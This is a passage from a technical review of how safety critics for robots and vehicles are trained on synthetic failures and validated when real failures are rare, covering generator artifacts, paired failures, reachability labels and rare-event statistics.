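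The finished detector, whose training data included synthetic videos, found 33 of 36 real failures and raised no false alarms in 41 clean episodes. The best detector trained only on real data found 28 failures and raised false alarms in five clean episodes. If the synthetic videos had taught the detector only to recognise marks left by the world model, they shouldn't have helped it find real failures. But the evidence is weak, because two detectors trained only on real data, with different numbers of safe examples and training updates, found 21 and 28 failures. That seven-failure gap is larger than the five-failure improvement from adding synthetic videos. Santhosh and colleagues didn't test whether the detector used the world model's marks, which they could do by adding generated videos of successful attempts and changing nothing else.

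The same concern applies to guard models for language-model agents. *ATBench* (2026) reports that a small language model became better at judging real agent runs after training on 2,000 synthetic ones. The model must therefore have learned something besides the marks of synthetic text, though it may still rely on them in part.

### Evidence by analogy from image forgery detectors

Researchers have studied generator marks extensively in work on detecting AI-generated images. Their results show how easily networks learn marks specific to one generator. This evidence applies to safety critics only by analogy, because a detector is meant to find such marks, while a critic should ignore them.

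Early work focused on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which leave subtle patterns, called fingerprints, in their images. *General GAN-generated image detection by data augmentation in fingerprint domain* (2022) explains that detectors do poorly on images from unfamiliar GANs because the fingerprints differ. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) suggests that detectors rely on fingerprints because learning one fake pattern is easier than learning all the ways an image can be real.

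Newer tests show the same weakness. *Look Closer* (2026) reports results for CNNSpot, a detector trained on images from the generator ProGAN. On compressed images, CNNSpot's accuracy was 99.96% for ProGAN but 75.00% for StyleGAN and 62.05% for BigGAN, where guessing would give about 50%. A detector that relies on ProGAN's fingerprint tends to classify other generators' images as real, because they lack it. A real failure carries no generator's fingerprint, so a critic that relied on one would rate the failure as safe.

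Marks can also come from how the data is stored. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examines GenImage, a collection in which the real images were JPEG files and the fakes were PNG files. This difference in format made one detector appear to improve when the researchers compressed the images. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examines a collection in which the JPEG settings alone separated real images from fakes. One detector reached an AUC of 0.9961 on this collection, but the researchers couldn't determine how much of that came from the compression. Robotics researchers could create the same problem by saving real and generated videos with different settings.

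A simple precaution is to store all images the same way. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes converting them all to JPEG with identical settings. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) goes further by using part of a generator to reconstruct each real image, producing a fake with the same content. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a related method and reports accuracy above 90% even on unfamiliar generators. But *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) warns that detectors can still learn unknown shortcuts after researchers remove the known ones.

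### Pairing failures with successes

The image researchers pair each real image with a fake so that only the generator's marks differ. A safety critic needs pairs in which the marks are the same and only the danger differs. For the car 11 m from the wall, engineers could use the same model to predict the results of full braking and of holding speed. Both predictions would carry the model's marks, but only holding speed would lead to a crash.

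*SafetyPairs* (2025) uses an image editor to change only the feature that makes a picture unsafe, which gives a safe and an unsafe version of the same scene. These pairs helped image guard models learn from fewer examples. The editor sometimes makes mistakes, so another model has to check the results.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a mathematical argument for pairs. If the data contains only one action for each situation, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the outcomes as well as one that uses it. Now suppose the data contains m pairs in which one action succeeded and another failed from the same situation. A predictor that ignores the action must give both the same score, and its best choice is 50%. With the standard logistic loss, its average loss over n examples is therefore at least

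(2m/n) · log 2

The same reasoning applies to a critic whose output depends only on whether a state is synthetic. With 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe synthetic states among 11,000 examples, its average loss is at least 0.126. Without the safe synthetic states, the loss could be zero. Pairs therefore penalise these shortcuts, but they do not guarantee that a network will learn the real hazard instead.

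### CureWM and actions with verified outcomes

Xu and colleagues, who developed the CureWM method, provide the closest direct evidence on what models learn from manufactured failures. They tested whether world models can predict if a robot's actions will complete a task, not whether a safety critic can recognise doomed states.

CureWM starts with a successful demonstration and alters the robot's actions partway through. Xu and colleagues take the alterations, such as a tilted wrist, from MiraBench and apply each at several levels of severity. They then execute the altered actions in a simulator or on a real robot to see what happens. They keep both the failures and the successes, and continue training an existing world model on these and the original data.

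Labelling every altered run as a failure without checking its outcome would have mislabelled 71% of the altered runs in the main test set, because 1,196 of the 1,680 still succeeded. Even at the highest severity, making an object slip while the robot carried it caused only 5 failures in 56 runs.

Because the simulator or robot produced every outcome, the recordings contain no marks of a generative model. The critic could still use the altered movement as a shortcut, for example by learning that a tilted wrist always means failure.

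### Why lower optimism is not enough

Xu and colleagues measure optimism as the share of failing action sequences that the model values above 0.5, where higher values mean success is more likely. A model that gave every action a value of 0.2 would have zero optimism, but it would also reject every successful action. They therefore also measure the value gap, the average value of successful actions minus that of failing ones.

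The table compares CureWM with a model trained for the same number of steps on the original data. LIBERO's simulated tasks come in four groups, and CureWM's altered runs all came from one of them, LIBERO-Goal. The last column gives the share of successful runs that the model predicted would fail.

| Tasks | Model | Optimism | AUC (chance is 0.5) | Successes predicted to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
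| LIBERO-Goal | Original data | 79.6% | 0.495 | 31.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | CureWM | 30.2% | 0.743 | 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Original data | 64.0% | 0.522 | 36.3% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | CureWM | 47.7% | 0.629 | 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | Original data | 53.9% | 0.466 | 57.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | CureWM | 37.4% | 0.587 | 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | Original data | 2.5% | 0.483 | 99.1% |
| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5% | 0.493 | 99.4% |

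On LIBERO-10, both models had very low optimism because they predicted failure for almost every run. Their AUC shows they couldn't tell successes from failures. On the other tasks, CureWM improved discrimination but left it far from reliable. The model in the table was the best of four training runs, whose optimism on LIBERO-Goal ranged from 30% to 43%. Most of the test runs came from demonstrations in the original training data, so these results are weak evidence of how the models perform on unfamiliar demonstrations.

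### Altered runs or a policy's own failures?

Xu and colleagues also compared CureWM's failures with those a robot policy produced on its own. They ran the policy for 8,000 episodes and collected 238 failures, 62% of them on two of ten tasks. They trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 from altered runs. The number of failures per task, the successful runs and the length of training were the same for both.

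| Failures added to the original data | Optimism | Average value of failing actions | Average value of successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Policy's own failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Failures from altered runs | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's failures lowered the model's values for failing and successful actions by similar amounts, so the model learned little about the difference between them. Training on failures from altered runs mostly lowered the values of failing actions. This may be because each altered run begins exactly like a successful one, while the policy's failures and successes differed from the first action onward.

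However, the test favoured CureWM, because all the test failures came from altered runs. The policy's own failures might have been more useful for predicting its other failures. This matters because a safety critic has to recognise failures that no generator produced.

### What happens when every altered run counts as a failure

An experiment with incorrect labels comes closest to testing the shortcut. Xu and colleagues trained a model with all altered runs labelled as failures, including the 580 that succeeded. Judged only by optimism on the training failures, this model looked better than CureWM, at 10.3% compared with 16.9%. But its average value for successful actions fell to 0.147, and its value gap was 0.062. On new altered runs, its optimism was 57.9% and its value gap was 0.103, compared with 30.2% and 0.282 for CureWM.

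CureWM did learn more than how to recognise the alterations. Xu and colleagues compared successes and failures with the same type and severity of alteration, so that neither could be used to predict the outcome. The average AUC within these groups rose from 0.537 to 0.714. For wrist tilts, the model became better at ranking runs, with overall AUC rising from 0.41 to 0.72, but it also wrongly predicted failure for 68% of successful runs, up from 35%.

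The successful altered runs seem to have helped, though the evidence is limited. Optimism ranged from 30.2% to 43.0% across four training runs that included them, compared with 43.4% and 49.0% in two that did not. Replacing them with similar runs from other demonstrations gave 44.8% and 60.1%, which suggests that successes and failures are most useful when they come from the same demonstration. Some of the differences were small, and the changes also affected how often the model saw each kind of data.

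### Failures on a real robot

In a hardware experiment, Xu and colleagues used world models that predict video of a robot arm moving a cup. They counted a prediction as success-like if an image encoder placed its final image closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure. A model trained only on successful demonstrations made success-like predictions for 27 of 30 failing action sequences, while CureWM did so for 10.

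Three people also watched generated videos without knowing which model had made them. For 15 failing sequences, the majority saw success in none of CureWM's videos, compared with eight from the world model before this training. They saw success in all five of CureWM's videos of successful sequences, so it wasn't generating failures every time.

These results don't show whether the model learned the causes of failure or just the types of alteration. A weak grip, an early release or a slip always caused failure in the hardware runs, so recognising one of these was enough to predict the outcome. Only wrist tilts sometimes left the task successful. CureWM also trained on 145 different recordings, compared with 31 for the model trained only on successes.

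The improvement didn't transfer to a second task, in which the arm had to pick up a coloured cube. A model trained on failures from the cube task made predictions for failing actions that looked less like successes than a comparison model's did. Training on cup failures first and then adapting the model to the cube scene made these predictions look slightly more like successes than the comparison model's.

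### Failures the generator never produces

A critic that ignores every generator mark can still miss failures if its training data covers too few types. Xu and colleagues tested this by leaving out one type of alteration at a time and training two new models without it. The table shows how often each model mistook failures of the missing type for successes, with the two groups of test failures combined.

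| Missing type | Number of failures | Original model | New model 1 | New model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | 56 | 71% | 36% | 29% |
| Early release | 67 | 72% | 33% | 40% |
| Unsteady contact | 32 | 72% | 56% | 63% |
| Wrist tilt | 57 | 68% | 72% | 72% |

Training on other failures helped the critic with weak grips and early releases, perhaps because the object leaves the gripper in both cases. It didn't help with wrist tilts. Xu and colleagues report only optimism for this test, so some of the improvement may come from the critic becoming more pessimistic in general.

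In another of their experiments, wider coverage improved failure detection. On simulated drawer and door tasks, a model trained on altered grasping runs detected failures with an AUC of 0.674, barely better than the original model's 0.634. Adding altered drawer and door runs raised the AUC to 0.839, although this also increased the amount of data.

Researchers can compare a generator's failures with those of a real policy. *Guardian* (2025) describes running a robot policy on 92 simulated tasks and labelling three failures per task by hand. The types and frequencies of these failures were similar to those in the synthetic data. A sample of this size can reveal common failures that the generator omits, but it may miss rare ones. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that steering a generator toward hazardous driving scenes can also produce near-copies of a few situations.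 The searches described earlier have a similar problem.

Using several generators can help with both marks and coverage. *Community Forensics* (2024) trains forgery detectors on images from thousands of generators so that they don't depend on the marks of any one. For a safety critic, engineers could combine learned dynamics models, scripted mistakes and trained opponents. But each source should supply safe examples as well as failures, because if all the synthetic examples are failures, the critic can still learn to treat anything synthetic as dangerous.

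### Adding a few real failures

A critic that predicts danger only in synthetic states would misclassify real failures, but adding a few of them to the training data could have little effect. If engineers add ten real failures to the 11,000 examples described earlier, this critic still scores 99.9%. The engineers would need to give the real failures more weight or train on them separately.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) examines software that detects programming errors and was trained on errors researchers had inserted into correct code. These detectors scored above 90% on similar test data, but when they scanned real software, fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct. Part of this drop may be because real errors are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct warnings, as in the Safiron example.

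The paper's remedy is to train first on inserted errors, which are plentiful, and then on real ones. This made the detectors perform well on realistic test data and current open-source software. A safety critic could be trained in the same order, though with only ten real failures it might memorise those cases instead of learning what they have in common.

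## How can such a critic be validated when real failures are rare?

The most direct check is to collect real failures not used in training and count how many the critic flags. When failures are rare, the sample is small and supports only a weak claim. Engineers therefore add checks that need few or no real failures, though each can miss certain kinds of error.

### How much a perfect score shows

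Suppose a critic flags each real failure with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it flags all n failures in a test is pⁿ. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a critic detects all 15 failures in a test, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 0.82. A critic that detects 82% of failures would still get a perfect score in about one test out of 20, so 15 out of 15 doesn't rule out a rate that low. When the sample is small, one miss lowers the bound considerably.

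| Independent failures | Lower bound if the critic flags all | Lower bound if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 15 | 82% | 72% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |
| 299 | 99% | 98% |

By the same method, FailureGen's detector, which found 33 of 36 real failures, has a lower bound of about 80%.

A high detection rate means little unless the critic warns while the agent can still avoid the failure. For example, a warning 1 m from a wall at 10 m/s comes too late. Engineers must also count false alarms on safe runs, because a critic that flags every run detects every failure.

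Testing the whole system, with the critic and its filter in control, raises a related question. If the system fails in a share r of runs, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show that r is below 1%, n must be large enough that a system failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.07

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 failure-free runs. If one run fails, the total rises to 473. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free runs needed is three divided by the failure rate, so showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

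### Why 100 transitions are not 100 failures

If engineers cut recordings of five crashes into 20 transitions each, they have 100 unsafe examples, but a critic that flags a car 5 m from a wall will probably also flag the same car a tenth of a second later. A perfect score on all 100 is therefore little more evidence than a perfect score on five crashes, for which the lower bound on the detection rate is 55% instead of 97%.

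Statisticians estimate the loss with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of transitions per crash and ρ is the correlation between results from the same crash. With 20 transitions per crash and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 transitions are equivalent to about 9.5 independent ones, which gives a lower bound of roughly 73%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to five. PROCO's check against 100 unsafe samples is similarly limited by the number of separate violations those samples come from.

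Separate crashes can also be related. If all 15 failures came from one robot with a loose wheel, they show only how well the critic detects that kind of failure. The calculation assumes that the test failures are a random sample of the failures that will occur in use, and no formula can correct for a type of failure that nobody has recorded.

### Systems with a known boundary

In simulation, engineers can test a critic on thousands or millions of states. For small systems they can also compute the true hazard boundary on a grid, as Hsu and colleagues did for their race car, and compare it with the critic's.

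*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) compared critics on 15 simulated systems with two to 13 state variables. A grid solution was practical for the seven systems with at most four variables. On all 15, Derajić also ran simulations from states on both sides of the critic's boundary and let the critic choose the actions. These tests used 20,000 to 2 million starting states, so chance had little effect on the error rates.

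Derajić used three measures:

- The false-safe rate is the share of states rated safe from which the simulated system failed.
- The false-unsafe rate is the share of states rated unsafe from which it stayed safe.
- The safe volume is the share of all states that the critic rated safe and from which the system stayed safe.

The third measure is necessary because a critic that rates every state as unsafe makes no false-safe errors. Studies also use different denominators for the false-safe rate, so their figures may not be directly comparable. If 100 of 1,000 states are doomed and the critic rates ten of those and all 900 others as safe, Derajić's definition divides the ten errors by the 910 states rated safe, which gives 1.1%. Other researchers divide by the 100 unsafe states, which gives 10%.

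### Where the labels came from

The critics in this comparison had the same network and training schedule and differed only in their labels. Some had no labels and learned only from the reachability equation, which has false solutions such as a large negative value everywhere. Others learned from labels produced by a search for safe trajectories. One search sampled actions at random from the whole permitted range. The other, Derajić's own method, tried only the extremes of that range, such as full braking or none.

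The braking car shows why the choice of search matters. From 11 m at 10 m/s, the car can stop in time only by braking almost fully throughout. If a search draws a random braking strength for each half second, fewer than three sequences in 1,000 stop the car in time. From 10.2 m, fewer than five in a million do. The search will then usually find no escape and label a safe state as unsafe. A search over the extremes needs to try only 16 sequences for the first two seconds, and one of them is constant full braking.

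The table gives averages over five training runs. The relative unicycle is a wheeled robot near a pedestrian who walks at a constant speed and heading.

| System | Source of labels | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Safe volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing rocket | No labels | 76.5% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Landing rocket | Sampled actions | 56.4% | 3.0% | 0.02 |
| Landing rocket | Extreme actions | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.24 |
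| Relative unicycle | No labels | 6.1% | 4.5% | 0.87 |
| Relative unicycle | Sampled actions | 0.3% | 37.1% | 0.87 |
| Relative unicycle | Extreme actions | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.93 |
| Vertical drone | No labels | 36.8% | 4.7% | 0.35 |
| Vertical drone | Sampled actions | none rated safe | 4.7% | 0.00 |
| Vertical drone | Extreme actions | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.58 |

On the unicycle, sampled actions produced the error expected from the car example. The critic rated about 13% of states as unsafe, but the robot stayed safe when it started from more than a third of those, or about 5% of all states. A test that counted only collisions would have missed this error, because the false-safe rate was 0.3%.

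The rocket results are harder to explain. Labels that miss escapes should make a critic too cautious, and this critic did rate only about one state in 20 as safe. Yet the rocket failed from more than half of those states. The critic chose the actions in these tests, so some failures may have come from poor actions in states where better ones would have landed the rocket safely. Without a grid solution for the rocket, the test can't distinguish a misplaced safety boundary from a poor escape policy. Either would cause a crash if the safety filter relied on the critic to choose the escape.

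Testing with the critic's own actions can also make the false-unsafe rate look too low. If the system stays safe from a state rated unsafe, the critic was almost certainly wrong, but if it fails, better actions might have kept it safe. In the drone example, the critic trained on sampled actions rated every state as unsafe, although more than half were safe. Its false-unsafe rate was only 4.7%, because its actions crashed the drone from most of the safe states. Comparing the critic with the grid solution revealed the error, since its safe set had no overlap with the true one.

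With labels from extreme actions, the average false-safe rate was below 1.2% on all 15 systems, and the safe volume was the highest or tied for the highest on each. On the seven systems with a grid solution, the overlap between the critic's safe set and the true one was 93% to 99.8% of their combined area. The differences between label sources were small on easy systems and large on unstable ones, where safety depends on committing early to an extreme action. The two searches used different amounts of computation, so the experiment doesn't show which is more efficient.

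The length of the search also mattered, because a short search can produce wrong labels even when the generator's dynamics are exact. For an underwater vehicle, a 0.8-second search was shorter than the time the vehicle needed to stop, and the resulting critic had a false-safe rate of 3.9%. Extending the search to four seconds lowered the rate to 1.2%.

These tests can reveal errors in the labels, the training and the critic's actions, but not errors in the dynamics, because the same equations produced both the labels and the tests. *VertexCBF* (2026), the conference paper on the method, leaves uncertain dynamics and hazards detected by cameras or other sensors to future work. Derajić also ran ten trials in which pedestrians deliberately crossed a real robot's path, and the robot avoided a collision every time. By the calculation above, ten trials without a collision rule out only collision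 rates above 26%.

### Certifying a learned safe set

For systems too large for a grid, engineers can turn the results of random simulations into a bound on the critic's errors. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, describe a procedure that works as follows:

1. Draw N random states from those the critic rates as safe.
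2. Simulate the critic's policy from each one.
3. Count the number k that end in failure.
4. Find the smallest ε that satisfies the inequality below.

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N,i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. With at least 1 − β confidence, at most a fraction ε of the states rated safe are doomed or failed. If k is zero, the inequality becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ β. Setting ε to 1% and β to 5% then gives the 299 runs calculated earlier.

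Simulated runs are easy to produce, so Lin and Bansal could require much higher confidence. They set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which makes an unlucky sample practically impossible. At that confidence, about 368,000 simulations without a failure would show that at least 99.99% of the states rated safe are safe.

Scenario optimisation treats each simulated state as a scenario that the safe set must satisfy, but permits discarding the k scenarios that fail. Conformal prediction gives the same inequality, and Lin and Bansal prove that its usual form, which sets aside data for calibration, is a special case of the scenario method. Using both would therefore not provide an independent check.

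An earlier version of the procedure certified only sets in which no simulation failed, so one bad state could force engineers to discard a large region around it. In a problem with three cars that had to avoid one another, accepting some failures increased the certified safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guarantee fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%. The simulated outcomes can also improve the critic. For a landing rocket that had to avoid no-go zones, Lin and Bansal could not certify any safe states at the 99.99% level until they retrained the network on simulated outcomes, which raised the certified volume to 0.19.

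The guarantee covers only the simulated dynamics. In the damp-road example, the critic that places its boundary at 8.3 m instead of 10 m would pass no matter how many states the engineers sampled, because the simulator overestimates the brakes just as the critic does. Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work, so their guarantee doesn't cover an opponent's pushes either.

It is also an average over randomly drawn states. If 0.01% of the states rated safe are doomed, a robot might never enter them, or they might all lie on a route it takes every day. The procedure also tests only states rated safe, so it can't detect safe states that the critic wrongly rates unsafe.

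### Estimating rare failure rates

Random starting states show how many states a critic misjudges. Engineers may also want to know how often a robot will fail in ordinary use, which depends on how often each disturbance occurs. Importance sampling makes the dangerous disturbances more common in simulation, then gives each run a weight that corrects for the change:

estimated failure probability = average of [p(x)/q(x) × failure(x)]

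Here x is the sequence of disturbances, p(x) is its real probability, q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation, and failure(x) is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

In the example of the car with unreliable brakes, the car starts 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes have a 20% chance of being weak in each half-second step. If we ignore total brake failure, the car crashes only if the brakes are weak in all of the first three steps, so the true crash probability is 0.2³, or 0.8%. In 1,000 ordinary simulations we would expect eight crashes, and the estimated crash probability would have a standard error of 0.28 percentage points.

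If the chance of weak brakes in those three steps is raised to 80%, about 512 of 1,000 simulations end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of (0.2/0.8)³, or 1/64, so the estimate is 512/64/1,000, which is again 0.8%. The standard error falls to 0.025 percentage points. Ordinary simulation would need about 130,000 runs to match that error.

To estimate how often a critic misses failures, engineers would use the same weights but count only the crashes the critic didn't flag. The search methods described earlier can help engineers choose which disturbances to make more common.

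*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that a poor choice can make an importance-sampling estimate much less accurate than an ordinary one. Suppose the driver also has a 1 in 200 chance of not braking at all, but the altered simulation includes this only once in 20,000 runs. There is then a 95% chance that it never appears in 1,000 runs, in which case the estimate would look precise but omit more than a third of the real risk. If it does appear once, its weight of 100 adds about ten percentage points to the estimate.

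Splitting doesn't require choosing new probabilities. Engineers define a series of stages that lead to failure, such as passing within 3 m of a wall, then 2 m, then 1 m. They keep the simulations that reach one stage and restart copies from there with new random disturbances. To estimate the probability of failure, they multiply the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before, as described in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

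If a failure requires six stages, each with a 10% chance once the previous one has occurred, its probability is one in a million. Estimating each stage separately with 1,000 runs, or 6,000 in total, would give a relative error of about 23% if the errors are independent. Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million runs to be as accurate.

Splitting needs a score that ranks states by how close they are to failure. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes finding a good score as highly non-trivial. A safety critic could provide the score, but using the critic under test would hide its mistakes. If the critic gives a safe rating to a state that leads to a crash, the procedure will probably discard that run before the crash.

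Neither method can correct wrong probabilities or wrong dynamics. If the brakes are actually weak 30% of the time, the true crash rate is 2.7%, more than three times the precise estimate of 0.8%. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that users generally choose scenario parameters themselves instead of deriving them from crash records. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the rates reflect what happens on real roads.

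### Combining many simulations with a few real trials

Real trials can correct a simulator's average error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. They run some trials both in reality and in simulation under matching conditions, then run many more in simulation alone. In its simplest form, the estimate is

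average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired trials

Suppose a filter keeps a robot safe in 98% of 2,000 simulations. In 60 paired trials, the simulated robot stays safe 58 times and the real one 54 times. The real robot's safety rate in these trials is 6.7 percentage points lower, and subtracting that from 98% gives a corrected estimate of 91.3%.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same precision. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72.

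For a second robot policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. With a different set of starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. More simulations can't make up for a weak correlation, because the uncertainty in the average difference depends on the number of real trials.

This limits what the method can show about rare failures. If none of 60 paired trials fails in reality or in simulation, the average difference between the two is zero. But the real robot could still fail in up to 4.9% of runs where the simulated one stays safe, and a million more simulations wouldn't lower that bound. The method is more useful for checking how often a filter interferes with ordinary tasks, since interventions are common enough to measure in 60 trials.

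The few real trials may therefore be better used to look for failures. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) argues that methods designed to estimate averages are inefficient at finding failures. Its method uses simulations and earlier real tests to choose the next real test, favouring both high predicted risk and conditions that earlier tests have not covered. The failures it finds can show where a critic is wrong. But the critic's detection rate on these failures doesn't estimate its rate in ordinary use unless engineers correct for how they chose the tests.

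### Holding out a whole generator

None of these checks directly tests whether the critic has learned to recognize a generator's artifacts. To test this, engineers can train the critic on failures from several generators and evaluate it on failures from another. For example, they could train on rollouts of a dynamics model, scripted mistakes and edited recordings, then test on falls caused by a trained opponent. They would repeat this with each generator held out in turn.

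The held-out generator must supply safe examples too, or a critic that treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous would get a perfect score. Engineers should also keep the original recordings behind the test examples out of training, since two generators that start from the same recording can produce near-copies. They need to choose the warning threshold before seeing the held-out results, because adjusting it to those results would make them part of the training. They should label every example with the same reliable method, such as replaying it in an accurate simulator, so that differences between generators' labels don't look like errors by the critic.

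A critic's accuracy may drop on a new generator because the critic relied on a generator's marks, or because the new generator produces different kinds of failure, as in CureWM's test with one type of alteration left out. To tell which, engineers can have both generators produce the same event, such as a car hitting a wall from 11 m at 10 m/s. If the critic recognises the event from only one generator, the difference in appearance is the likely reason.

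The worst result across the four generators is more informative than the average, which could hide a complete failure on one of them. Even if the generators were a random sample of all the kinds of failure, passing with all four would show, with 95% confidence, only that the critic would pass on at least 47% of those kinds. The generators aren't a random sample, so the evidence is weaker than that.

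Generators can also share a mistake. If all four use a physics engine with the wrong friction, holding one out won't reveal it. Running the same scenarios in two independently built simulators can reveal some of these errors, because if the results disagree, at least one simulator is wrong. *SimFusion* (2026), which tests automated driving with a simulator that needs little compute and a more realistic one, treats their agreement as something to measure before relying on either. Agreement still doesn't prove that both are right, since even independently built simulators can share an error.

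### Near misses

Near misses are real events, far more common than crashes, and each one sets a lower bound on the values the critic should predict. If a recorded car stops 0.5 m from a wall, a margin of at least 0.5 m was achievable from every earlier state in the recording. The reachability value V assumes the best possible actions, so it must be at least 0.5 in all of those states. A negative value in any of them is a false-unsafe error. This bound doesn't apply to a critic trained against a worst-case opponent, because the real disturbances may have been milder than the worst case.

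Finding false-safe errors this way requires knowing that the driver did everything possible to avoid a crash. Suppose the car was 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the driver braked fully. A critic that had learned a braking rate of 6 m/s² would predict a final margin of about 2.2 m, but on the damp road the car stops 0.5 m from the wall. The 1.7 m difference shows, without a crash, that the critic overestimated the margin. If the driver had braked gently, the small margin might reflect that choice instead of an error in the critic.

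Distances like these also give engineers a number from every run, whether or not it ends in a crash, which makes it easier to combine real and simulated data. *Sim2Val* (2025) used real drives through intersections and matching simulations to estimate the average closest distance. With a correlation above 0.9 between the real and simulated distances, 138 paired drives gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone. But an average distance is little help in judging the few drives that come closest to a collision, and some failures happen without the distance shrinking first. For example, a cup held by a gripper is as far from the floor just before the gripper opens as it was a minute earlier.

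### Staged failures

Engineers can also cause harmless failures on purpose. To test the car on the damp road, they could paint a line 9 m ahead and brake fully from 10 m/s. The car would cross the line at about 3 m/s. If the critic, told that the line was a wall, had rated the starting state as safe, the test would have exposed a false-safe error with real brakes on a real road. Because full braking is the best the car can do, one run is enough to show that the state was doomed, apart from small variations between runs, though one run would not be enough for a robot with many joints.

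Some failures, such as spilled sweets and badly thrown tomatoes, are cheap enough to stage directly. Others need a cheap substitute for the valuable object, such as the plastic cup that Rahtz and colleagues suggested using for training, or a harness that catches a walking robot as it falls. With staging, a critic could be tested on 100 separate failures instead of 15. If it flagged all of them, the lower bound on its detection rate would be 97%, but only for failures like the staged ones.

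The substitute has to match the original in whatever causes the failure. A plastic cup may slip from a gripper at a different force from a porcelain one, and a harness can hold a robot up slightly before it falls. Slow tests have the same weakness. On the damp road at 5 m/s, the predicted and actual stopping distances differ by only 0.4 m, so a dangerous error can look like measurement noise. A slow test also can't reveal brakes that fade only when they get hot.
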